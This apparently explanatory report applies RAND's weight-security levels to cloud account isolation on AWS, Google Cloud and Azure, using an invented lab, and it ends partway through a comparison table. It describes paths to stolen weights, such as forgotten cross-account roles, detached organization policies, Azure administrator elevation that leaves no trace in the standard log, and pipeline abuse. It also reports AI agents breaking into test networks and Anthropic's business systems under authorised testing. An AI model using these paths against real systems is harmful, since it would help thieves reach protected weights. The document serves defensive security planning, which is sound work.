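# Which RAND security levels for AI model weights can cloud account isolation reach?

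## The five RAND security levels and the parts of a cloud organization

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. They are stored in files, which for the largest models run to terabytes. Anyone who copies these files can run the model if they also have enough computers and a description of its architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together. The thief avoids paying for training and escapes the monitoring and usage limits that the developer places on its own service.

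The non-profit research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, in 2024. The report sorts attackers into five classes and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the class of attacker that a system at that level should stop. Many developers keep their weights with a commercial cloud provider such as AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. The usual protections there are separate accounts, separate encryption keys and tight limits on who may use either. Which level these protections can reach depends on what each level requires and what a cloud account separates.

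### How RAND built the levels

RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights, not sabotage of a model, misuse through its public interface or theft of the ideas behind it. RAND focused on weights partly because much of a model's cost goes into producing them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard than other targets of theft, such as a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. Terabytes of weights have to leave over a network or on a disk, where someone may notice. Even so, by 2024 the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

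The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security; the rest came from national security agencies, the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The team used the interviews and the published record to identify 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it entirely. The others are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. Most of the vectors have documented real-world uses. The team included a few others because most of the experts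 who commented thought they were likely to emerge, or because several experts reported cases that never became public.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defenses. An operation succeeds if it makes progress toward the weights, which may be one step in a longer chain. The final numbers are a rough center of the opinions RAND heard, and the team discarded scores that documented cases contradicted.

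The team assigned each security measure to a level largely on the basis of these scores. A measure went to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack it defends against. For example, eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so the defenses against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. The team then revised the lists in rounds of consultation to account for measures that depend on one another and for the need for several layers of defense.

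RAND suspects that the scores are, if anything, too low, because most operations by the strongest states never come to light and a state that has already built its tools can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND also assumes that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret. A developer whose own government might act against it faces more risk than the scores suggest.

### Five attackers, five levels

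RAND calls the attacker classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. They grade the operation rather than the organization, so a capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it spends little effort on a target and may count as OC3 when it commits itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions. It renames the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for ideas, but their content is the same.

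| Attacker class | Comparable operation | What it starts with | Who this includes | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; hacker groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely thwart most of these efforts |
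| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, real access to sensitive systems | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart these attackers |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of these operations |
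| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these |

RAND deliberately used weaker wording in the last column for the higher levels. In RAND's view, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a separate document from 2026, is an attempt to turn that level into requirements. SL4 concerns OC4 operations, which are routine for the most capable states. Each of these states can run more than a hundred a year.

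OC3 includes both a criminal gang that has a million dollars but no access and a single employee who has a login but no budget. RAND grouped them because a robust defense against either costs about the same, and the SL3 list combines the measures against both. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. The grouping matters for cloud design because at SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker is one of its own people, perhaps an administrator.

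### What it means to meet a level

Each level has a list of benchmark measures, which are RAND's estimate of the minimum a system needs to reach that level's goal. The lists are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything from SL1 and SL2. A developer cannot make up for weakness in one kind of protection by strengthening another. Extra work against malicious code does not stop a bribed employee, and thoroughly defending the main copy of the weights helps little if a less protected copy exists elsewhere.

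RAND also says that the lists are meant to calibrate a security team's judgment and are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer may leave out a measure and reach the same goal in another way. The benchmark is most useful for showing that a developer *consistently* falls short of what experts expect.

Asking whether a lab meets SL3 can therefore mean asking whether it has put the measures on the SL3 list in place, or whether an OC3 attacker would fail to steal its weights. A competent reviewer can mostly settle the first question by inspection, but the second requires a forecast about an attack that nobody has yet attempted. RAND defines the levels by whether the attacker would fail, and offers the list as a guide to that. A lab could install every SL3 measure badly and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, or it could replace one measure with something as good and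 keep them.

The experts largely agreed on the guide's lists for SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, with some wanting the whole list a little stricter and others a little looser. Their disagreement over SL4 and SL5 was conceptual. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 list was enough to secure weights against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anyone who says that a design "reaches SL4" is therefore relying on a compromise between experts who disagreed about what SL4 requires.

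Two of the disagreements bear directly on cloud design. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts were also divided over limits on how much data may leave a system that holds weights. Some called these limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. The experts agreed more on which measures belong on a list than on which ones matter most. So if a lab has, say, two thirds of a list in place, nobody can tell it with much authority how much security the missing third would add.

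Estimates varied little for the four categories of ordinary computer intrusion, but widely for physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Accounts and permissions work mainly against ordinary intrusion, so the estimates most relevant to them are among the more consistent ones. Nearly everyone also stressed modern, well-run security foundations, with confidential computing as the next strategic step. Confidential computing processes data in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should be unable to read. RAND did not consider the technology ready for production in mid-2024.

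### Accounts, permissions and keys

A cloud customer rents machines and storage and controls them by sending requests over a network, for example to start a machine or read a file. The provider's control plane (the systems that manage machines, permissions and keys for all customers) checks each request and then carries it out or refuses it. Every request comes from an identity, which may be a logged-in person or a program running under a role, a set of permissions the program takes on while it works.

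The basic container in a cloud organization is the account, which Google Cloud calls a project and Azure a subscription. AWS's *SRA building blocks* describes an account as a boundary for security, access and billing, where a new identity has no permissions until someone grants them. AWS recommends putting sensitive data in separate accounts so that fewer people and processes can access it and a break-in to another account doesn't spread to it. The boundary is logical, meaning that the provider's software keeps accounts apart even though virtual machines from different accounts, or different customers, may run on the same physical hardware.

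A cloud organization groups a customer's accounts under a common root. Administrators can set organization policies at the root or at a branch below it, which limit what anyone in the accounts underneath may do.

Encryption adds a second check. A key management service holds encryption keys and uses them on request. Usually each large file has its own data key, which the service encrypts under a master key that never leaves the service. To open the file, a program (or the storage system acting for it) sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the requester's permissions, decrypts the data key and returns it. Someone who copies only the stored file can't read it. For stronger protection, the master key can be kept in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs cryptographic operations without releasing its keys.

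The provider and the customer share the work of protecting all this. The provider protects the buildings, the hardware and the control plane. The customer decides which accounts exist, who may do what in them, which keys protect which files, and what software runs on the rented machines. RAND notes that organizations gain a variety of protections from the provider simply by using a modern cloud. But RAND wrote its lists for AI developers, and a developer in a commercial cloud cannot redesign the provider's part or inspect much of it.

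### Where the three providers differ

The same account structure gives different protection on different clouds, mostly because providers differ in what they let the top level of the organization do to the accounts below it.

On AWS the main organization policy is the service control policy. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that it limits permissions but never grants them. An action goes through only if every level above the account allows it and someone has separately granted permission for it. The limits apply even to the root user of a member account, the login that otherwise has full power there. They do not apply to the management account at the top of the organization, the roles that AWS's own services use, or outsiders whom a storage bucket's own access policy lets in. A second type of policy, the resource control policy, limits access to the resource itself and can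 block those outsiders. Switching off the service control policy type at the organization's root detaches every such policy at once, and switching it back on does not reattach them.

Google Cloud uses the term "organization policy" for a constraint on how services may behave, such as which storage resources a project may use. According to Google Cloud, a policy set on a project replaces the one above it unless the customer has marked the project's policy to inherit. A policy set at the root is therefore binding only if nobody lower down can set a competing one. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* describes the effective permissions on a resource as the union of those granted on it and those granted anywhere above it. An engineer with permission to read storage across the whole organization can therefore read the weights, however strict the grants in the weights' own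 project. The customer needs a deny policy to remove that access, and deny policies also pass down the hierarchy.

Azure, by contrast, uses Azure Policy to control the state of resources and a separate system of role assignments to control who may act on them. Azure Policy checks resources regardless of who changed them, and where several policies overlap, the result is the most restrictive combination, according to Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions effect basics*. The weak point is the company directory that holds everyone's identity. A Global Administrator of that directory may have no access to any subscription, yet Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* explains how that person can gain the power to assign access in all of them. This change is recorded in the directory's activity log but not in the standard one, so a security team that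 watches only the standard log will miss it. The people who can reach the weights on Azure therefore include every Global Administrator, whatever the role assignments on the weights' own subscription show.

### The example lab

What follows uses an invented AI lab as an example. The lab has one frontier model with 1 TB of weights, which is about 500 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each. It uses one cloud provider and has divided its work among seven accounts.

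| Account | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Management | The top of the organization: creates accounts, sets organization policies, pays the bills. Runs nothing else |
| Logging | Receives the records of requests made in the other six accounts |
| Keys | Holds the master keys that protect the weights |
| Weight storage | Holds the encrypted weight files |
| Training | Runs the large training jobs and writes new weights to storage |
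| Research | Runs experiments on trained models, such as fine-tuning |
| Inference | Runs the finished model for customers and for the lab's own staff |

RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection. The lab has four of them: training, research, internal use and a public interface. Its inference account serves the last two. The fifth setting is giving weights to other organizations to run on their own premises, which the lab does not do.

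Suppose the lab uses AWS and a new inference server starts up. The server runs under a role in the inference account and requests the weights from the storage account. A request from one AWS account to another needs permission on both sides, so the control plane checks that the role has been granted access, that the storage side grants it too, and that no organization policy forbids it. The weights are encrypted, so the server also needs permission to use a master key in the keys account, which requires the same checks. Records of these steps go to the logging account, and the weights are decrypted into the server's memory. Someone with a stolen password for the research account would fail the first check, unless that login had been given a way to reach the weights. An intruder who has taken over the inference server would pass every check, because the server's role already has the permissions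 it needs.

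## Sorting the RAND measures by who can meet them

The first step in judging a cloud design is to work out who can meet each measure on RAND's lists. An engineer at the example lab can switch on logging in an afternoon, but can't move the lab's machines into a room of their own, because the provider owns the room.

The table below sorts the measures most relevant to cloud hosting into three groups. The sorting is a judgment about how commercial clouds work and does not come from RAND. "Customer" means the lab can meet the measure by configuring an ordinary account or writing its own software. "Special service" means the provider must sell or agree to something beyond an ordinary account. "Not standard" means the lab would need a custom arrangement or its own facility.

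| Level | Measure | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encryption of the weights, at least 128-bit | Customer |
| SL1 | Main copies in a standard provider's data centers | Customer (comes with any account) |
| SL1 | Access only for the staff groups that need it | Customer |
| SL1 | A log of who opened the weights and when | Customer |
| SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Customer |
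| SL2 | 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Customer |
| SL2 | Guarded data centers | Customer (comes with any account) |
| SL2 | Physical security keys for staff who log in to sensitive systems | Customer |
| SL2 | Logs that accept new entries but no edits | Customer |
| SL2 | Blocking of, or regular searches for, stray copies | Customer |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed storage locations | Customer |
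| SL3 | Reviewed interfaces for all use of the weights | Customer |
| SL3 | Two-person approval of changes to sensitive code | Customer |
| SL3 | A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data | Special service |
| SL3 | Machines for weights and keys that no one else shares | Special service |
| SL3 | Two locked doors or checkpoints, frequent sweeps for intruders | Special service |
| SL4 | A 24-hour wait before changes to the weight interface | Customer |
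| SL4 | Confidential computing | Special service, in part |
| SL4 | A physically separate setup, in at least its own room | Not standard |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how much data can leave | Not standard |
| SL4 | Purpose-built hardware on every outside connection | Not standard |
| SL4 | Logs that the hardware itself protects from editing | Not standard |
| SL4 | Source-code audits of all hardware | Not standard |
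| SL5 | Keys with no recovery route | Customer, if it holds its own keys |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or weights sealed in HSM-like devices | Not standard |
| SL5 | Armed guards, and nobody alone with the system | Not standard |
| SL5 | Formally verified hardware for critical parts | Not standard |

The customer can meet every measure in the table up to SL2, including physical security. At SL1, RAND lists standard cloud providers' data centers as the physical security measure, and at SL2 it says that keeping weights in them satisfies the requirement for guarded buildings.

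Ordinary cloud services fall short from SL3 upward. RAND asks for a network dedicated to sensitive data and gives AWS GovCloud, a separately run government region, as an example, adding that standard AWS does not qualify. It also rules out sharing machines with other organizations, a practice it calls common among cloud providers. At SL4, it suspects that no standard cloud service can supply the physical isolation it wants, though a "more boutique service" might. A cloud arrangement does not qualify unless it gives the lab's hardware at least a separate room. At SL5, RAND does not think off-the-shelf products can defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

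Some of these placements are debatable. A large provider may already sweep its halls for intruders every hour, but the lab cannot configure that and has to rely on the provider's evidence. Providers can sell confidential computing, but RAND wants it to withstand physical attack, and the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not. The table omits one SL3 measure, which bars third-party services from having access to the weights, because its group depends on how one reads it. Taken literally, it would forbid every commercial cloud, including GovCloud. Since the same list recommends GovCloud, RAND presumably did not count the cloud provider as a third-party service.

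### What an account diagram leaves out

RAND's summary tables contain 164 measures, not counting the instruction at each level to keep all measures from lower levels. Many have nothing to do with the cloud. The next table counts those that RAND puts under staff, testing, incident response, the security team, maintenance and company policy.

| Level | Measures added at this level | Of these, staff, testing and organization | Running total |
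|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 26 | 4 | 4 of 26 |
| SL2 | 40 | 13 | 17 of 66 |
| SL3 | 40 | 13 | 30 of 106 |
| SL4 | 41 | 17 | 47 of 147 |
| SL5 | 17 | 4 | 51 of 164 |

The table gives only a rough count of the measures outside cloud configuration, and the real number is higher. The count includes a few measures that a lab would partly build in its cloud accounts, such as a decoy copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when someone opens it. But it omits many more that concern laptops, office doors and printed paper, which RAND lists elsewhere.

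They are also expensive. At SL3 the security team needs at least 24 people, or 5 percent of the organization's headcount if it has more than 480 employees. The lab runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It pays an elite outside team to attack it and gives that team its designs, its code and a set of employee credentials. At SL4 the security team grows to about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with state attackers.

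Suppose the example lab has 300 employees, four of them in security. Even if it set up all seven accounts perfectly, it would still be 20 people short of the SL3 benchmark, and a diagram of the accounts would not show the shortfall.

### The list test and the attacker test

We can judge whether a lab meets a level in two ways. It passes the *list test* if it has the level's measures, or equally good substitutes, in place, and it passes the *attacker test* if it would stop the matching class of attacker.

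The list test and the attacker test can give different answers for software updates. A lab has 21 days to install security updates on production systems under the SL2 list, and seven days for critical ones under the SL3 list. A lab that installs an update on day 20 passes the list test at SL2. Whether it passes the attacker test depends on how quickly an OC2 attacker can turn the published flaw into a working attack, and that time is getting shorter.

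The heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, made this point in a joint statement on June 22, 2026, which the US National Security Agency published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They warn that AI makes attacks easier and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They expect assumptions about cyber risk to go out of date in months. They also tell executives that "it is not enough to have controls" and that executives must be confident the controls will work in a real incident, which is close to the attacker test. The statement is a call to action and offers no data, so its credibility depends on what the agencies know but do not publish.

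### How the 2024 scores have aged

RAND's lists depend on its feasibility scores, which describe mid-2024. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent.

Attackers can exploit flaws in the code of the access control system, which is the kind of software that keeps cloud accounts apart. RAND gave OC1 and OC2 attackers a 1 for this attack and OC3 attackers a 2, so the defenses against this attack start at SL3, the first level whose attacker scores above 1. If an AI tool raised an OC2 attacker's chance of success above 20 percent, the same rule would move those defenses down to SL2. The published list would not change, so a lab that followed it would pass the list test but fail the attacker test. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time.

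There is now some evidence that it has. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by letting them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They did so in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

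*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. OC1's budget of $1,000 would pay for about 20 such runs, but RAND's scores describe a single operation. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, well within the lowest band, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real attempts on one target are not independent, since a network without a usable flaw resists all of them, but a score of 1 is still less reassuring when an attacker can afford many attempts.

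The test was easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 notes. The target was a simulated corporate network and had no cloud organization built to guard weights. An amateur using the public version of the model cannot expect the same result.

In a smaller exercise, AISI's own staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's cloud platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. Incorrect configuration is one of RAND's attack vectors, and account isolation consists almost entirely of configuration. The exercise suggests that attackers could use models to find such mistakes, but it is equally a reason for labs to search for them first.

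AI may also have changed the supply of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model found thousands of them on its own. In 2024 RAND treated large stocks of zero-days as a mark of state attackers and cited them as a reason to require four independent layers of defense at SL4. Anthropic's finding makes it harder to assume that only states can build such stocks, though it does not mean that criminals had the same supply, since Anthropic arranged early access to the model with major software firms.

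Other evidence points to a more modest change. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, many of them run with cheap open models. But the agency found that these attacks exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, similarly finds that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, but that the attacker still has to gain access to the target, check that the attack works and exercise judgment.

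It is also unclear whether weak attackers have gained the most from AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack using RAND's attacker classes. They split each attack into steps and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine, but the increase was not consistently larger for weak or strong attackers. Human experts provided the estimates for one scenario, and language models playing experts produced the rest. The estimates concern the AI of 2025, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

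RAND's scores for the weaker attacker classes are probably the most out of date, because the strongest attackers already had the maximum score of 5 on several ordinary intrusion attacks in 2024.

Strong AI agents also make RAND's classes ambiguous. An amateur's operation with OC1's budget and a strong AI agent is OC1 by cost, but by capability it may be OC2 or OC3. If capability determines the class, the security levels keep their meaning, but many more people can mount the higher classes of operation. If the class depends on cost instead, the SL1 measures may no longer stop OC1. RAND's definitions compare operations by capability, which favors the first reading, though RAND wrote them before the question was pressing. On either reading, a lab that settled for SL2 because it expected only opportunists should reconsider.

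### What RAND's 2026 report changes

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's follow-up on July 20, 2026. Its levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, build on the weight levels. To protect an insight, a developer first has to reach a suitable level for the weights of the models that use it, then add further measures. The weights need protection partly because someone who has them can work out some of the innovations behind them.

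The follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also confirms that the levels are meant to describe what it would probably take to protect a given insight against a given class of attacker, leaving the developer to decide which insights deserve the effort. A lab might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, so anyone claiming "SL4" now needs to specify what the lab is protecting.

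For a cloud design, the main change is that accounts can cover less of the problem for insights than for weights. A lab can gather weights in one storage account because they are files, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle, so that fewer places hold a complete insight and fewer people know all of it. They count 44 attack vectors for insights, compared with 38 for weights. In 2024, RAND gave the two weakest classes of attacker a score of 1 for stealing weights through bribery. For insights, the experts in the new study rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for OC1, since a researcher can give away an idea in a casual conversation.

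## What separate accounts contribute, and up to which level

The protection a separate account gives the weights depends on what its boundary blocks and how many people and systems can already cross it.

### How the boundary stops an intruder

Suppose an intruder steals an administrator's login for the example lab's research account on AWS. The login can do almost anything inside that account. The intruder lists the account's files but finds no weights, because the list covers only that account's storage and the weights are in a separate storage account. The intruder then finds the weight store's name in a planning document and requests a file from it. AWS denies the request because nobody in the storage account has granted this login access.

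An administrator can write new permissions, so the intruder next adds one for the login to read the weight store. AWS again denies access, because both accounts must grant it and the intruder controls only the research account. The storage account lists the few roles that may read the weights, and nobody can edit that list without permission in that account.

The intruder's best remaining option is a role in the storage account that people from the research account can assume. Engineers create such roles for convenience, for example to let a researcher delete old files, and then forget about them. At SL2, RAND asks the security team to track which people, devices, services and roles can reach which resources, and to remove unnecessary permissions frequently. In a cloud organization, much of that work is finding these forgotten roles.

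If the forgotten role has administrator rights, the intruder has crossed the account boundary, and only the organization policies still restrict them. These policies also apply to the storage account's administrators, but they can't block all reads of the weights, because the inference servers have to read them. An administrator of the storage account might let another login use the servers' permissions, unless a separate policy prevents changes to those permissions.

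Only AWS requires a grant on both sides. On Google Cloud and Azure, a grant on the weight store, or at a level above it, is enough, and the caller's own project or subscription doesn't need to grant anything. The AWS rule helps more against mistakes than against determined attacks. If a storage administrator accidentally opens the weights to the whole research account, an ordinary researcher still can't read them without a grant in that account, but an intruder with administrator rights in the account can add one.

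Account boundaries also limit the damage from leaked credentials, which are common. RAND cites a scan of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, that found 57 working AWS keys. Someone who finds a key leaked from the research account can reach whatever its owner could, which in a well-separated organization does not include the weights.

### The example lab, account by account

The lab opens the management account first, because the other accounts need a root to belong to. The lab runs nothing else in this account, because service control policies do not restrict programs in it.

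The lab sets up the **logging** account next, so that logging starts before there is anything to steal. Researchers have no permissions in this account, and an organization policy stops administrators of other accounts from turning logging off. SL1 requires a record of who opened the weights, but all three providers generally leave logging of individual file reads off by default. A lab that accepts the defaults may therefore record only changes to the weight store. The logging account's own administrators could still edit the logs, so for SL2 the lab also needs a retention lock, a storage setting that stops everyone from changing or deleting a record for a fixed period.

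The lab then creates the **keys** account, so that no administrator of the storage account also controls the keys to the files.

The **weight storage** account holds files and runs no machines, so it has no server software to attack. This fits RAND's main theme at SL3, which is reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker can reach and probe). The lab puts three restrictions on this account.

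- *No public access.* In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, a case that RAND cites. The cause was a shared link that gave far more access than its creator intended. On Azure, a ban on public access therefore has to cover signed links, which work for anyone who has them.
- *Access only from named networks.* A thief who steals a server's credentials and uses them from a computer at home gets nothing. This also fits an SL2 measure that allows work with the weights only from an internal network, or through a private connection to it.
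- *No copying to outside accounts.* This takes several rules. The weight store can refuse readers from outside the organization, but a thief who controls one of the lab's own roles can read the files and write them to an outside account. A policy on the lab's roles can forbid that. The thief can then use a personal AWS login on the lab's machine, and the lab's policies on its own roles do not cover that login. So the lab also has to configure its network connection to AWS storage to carry requests only for storage that the lab owns. If the machine has an open route to the internet, the thief can ignore all of this and upload the files anywhere.

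The **training** account needs permission to add new weights but not to read other models. Copies of the weights also accumulate there, because training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let a job resume after a crash. A job that saves a 1 TB checkpoint every three hours makes eight full copies a day, or 480 in two months if nobody deletes the old ones. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model, though engineers may think of checkpoints as temporary files.

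The **research** account has the most users and the most varied software, so it is the most likely place for a break-in. It gets no direct permission to read the main weight files. The **inference** account is exposed to the public, so its role can read the finished model but cannot change it or read any other model.

The table matches this design to RAND's measures.

| What the lab sets up | Measure | Level | What remains open |
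|---|---|---|---|
| Weight store readable only by named roles | Access only for the staff groups that need it | SL1 | Whether the groups are small enough |
| Recording of every file read | A log of who opened the weights and when | SL1 | What a server does with the weights after loading them |
| Logs in a separate account with a retention lock | Logs that accept new entries but no edits | SL2 | Whether anyone examines them |
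| Limits on outside copying, and searches of every account | Blocking of, or regular searches for, stray copies | SL2 | Checkpoints on disks attached to training machines |
| One main weight store, with copies only where the work needs them | A few centrally managed storage locations | SL3 | Who approves a new copy |
| Organization policies | Security rules that code enforces, wherever feasible | SL3 | Who can change the policies |

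At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may make unrecorded copies of the weights, provided the lab prevents or searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, RAND still allows separate copies for training, research and production, but several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights. No account setting provides that approval process, so the lab has to remove permission to copy from everyday roles and build a procedure that grants it case by case.

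RAND calls keeping the weights in a limited number of controlled and monitored locations a prerequisite for many other forms of security. A lab can't limit who uses the weights, or how much data leaves with them, if it doesn't know where they are. Limiting these locations is probably the most important thing the storage account does.

### What joins the accounts again

More people could open the weight storage account than the five administrators a diagram may show, because some of the lab's systems can access every account.

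**Administrators of the root.** When an organization on AWS creates a new account, AWS by default adds a role that gives administrators of the management account full control of it. The lab's policies limit what that role can do in the storage account, but AWS exempts the management account from them, so its administrators can detach the policies before using the role. Google Cloud exempts no project from such policies, but anyone with the policy administrator role at the root can rewrite them, and a super administrator of the company's Google directory can take control of the root. On Azure, Global Administrators can give themselves similar power.

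**Deployment pipelines.** A deployment pipeline is the system that installs approved code and creates cloud resources in each account, so it needs a powerful role wherever it works. Someone who changes the pipeline's instructions can make it grant access to the weights, and every permission check succeeds because the lab gave the pipeline those permissions. At SL2, RAND puts code and settings that affect security in the same sensitive category as direct access to the weights. At SL3, two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and it must be impossible to bypass this rule, such as by forcing a submission or editing the files directly. Many engineering teams keep an emergency option to skip review, which an intruder can also use.

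At SL1, RAND recommends single sign-on, one login system for everything, because it leaves attackers fewer ways in. But whoever runs that system may be able to reset a weight administrator's login or add someone to the administrators' group. RAND also cites the 2022 breach at Okta, which provides login systems to other companies and said the breach affected hundreds of them. The lab could give administrators of the root and of weight storage separate logins with their own security keys. It would then have two login systems to defend, though the second would serve only a handful of people.

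The people who use separate accounts also connect them. If one engineer administers both the research and weight storage accounts from the same laptop, malware on it can use both logins. According to RAND, the attackers who breached the password manager LastPass started with media software, more than two years out of date, on an employee's personal computer.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

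Intruders can also enter a company's systems through third-party software, since a business tool often needs access to the data it works with. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that AI agents from the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic program that lets outsiders test its systems. The agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

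*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) cites an Anthropic statement that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the business tools. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that the agents also reached some business contact details and basic user account records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

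The case is some evidence that attackers can break into business systems without reaching the weights. 凤凰网 cites people familiar with the matter who say that Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers. If so, it had good reason to report any path to the weights that it found. In the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, another of RAND's examples, attackers did get further, entering through a heating and air-conditioning contractor and going on to steal customers' card data.

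It is weak evidence about separate accounts, though. Nobody has published how Anthropic divides its cloud, so the barrier may have been an account boundary, a separate login system or something else. It is also not known whether Cathedral tried to go further. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, which a responsible tester should do but a thief would not. Anthropic disputes how fully Cathedral disclosed its activity, and Chowdhary notes that neither side's account is settled. A criminal group in RAND's OC3 class could keep working for months from the same starting point, searching the internal messages for passwords or using them to learn whom to deceive.

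The intrusion also exposed a weakness that an account diagram would not show, which is the risk from outside applications connected to company systems. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. He called the problem widespread but thought Anthropic could have managed its vendors better, according to 凤凰网. RAND addresses this risk in its supplier requirements. At SL2, the security team reviews every new vendor. At SL3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material, including material other than weights, must have security comparable to the lab's own. For the example lab, a sales tool should have no role in any of the seven accounts, and a security scanner that can read all of them needs as much scrutiny as the deployment pipeline.

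### Three layouts compared

A lab can keep everything in one account, give each environment its own account, or put the weights in a separate cloud organization with its own root. The example lab uses the second option, with extra accounts for logs, keys and weight files.

Counting the people who could open the weights gives a rough comparison of these layouts. Suppose 30 of the lab's 300 employees have administrator rights in a single shared account. With seven accounts, five people administer weight storage, but four others run the root, three run the deployment pipeline and three run the login system, so 15 people could open the weights. A separate organization with its own login system and pipeline might need only six. Suppose also that attackers have a 2 percent chance of capturing each person's login in a year, independently of the others. The chance that they capture at least one of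 *n* logins is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Layout | What it adds | What it costs | People who could open the weights | Yearly chance of losing at least one login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared account | Little beyond the permissions inside the account | Least work | 30 | 45% |
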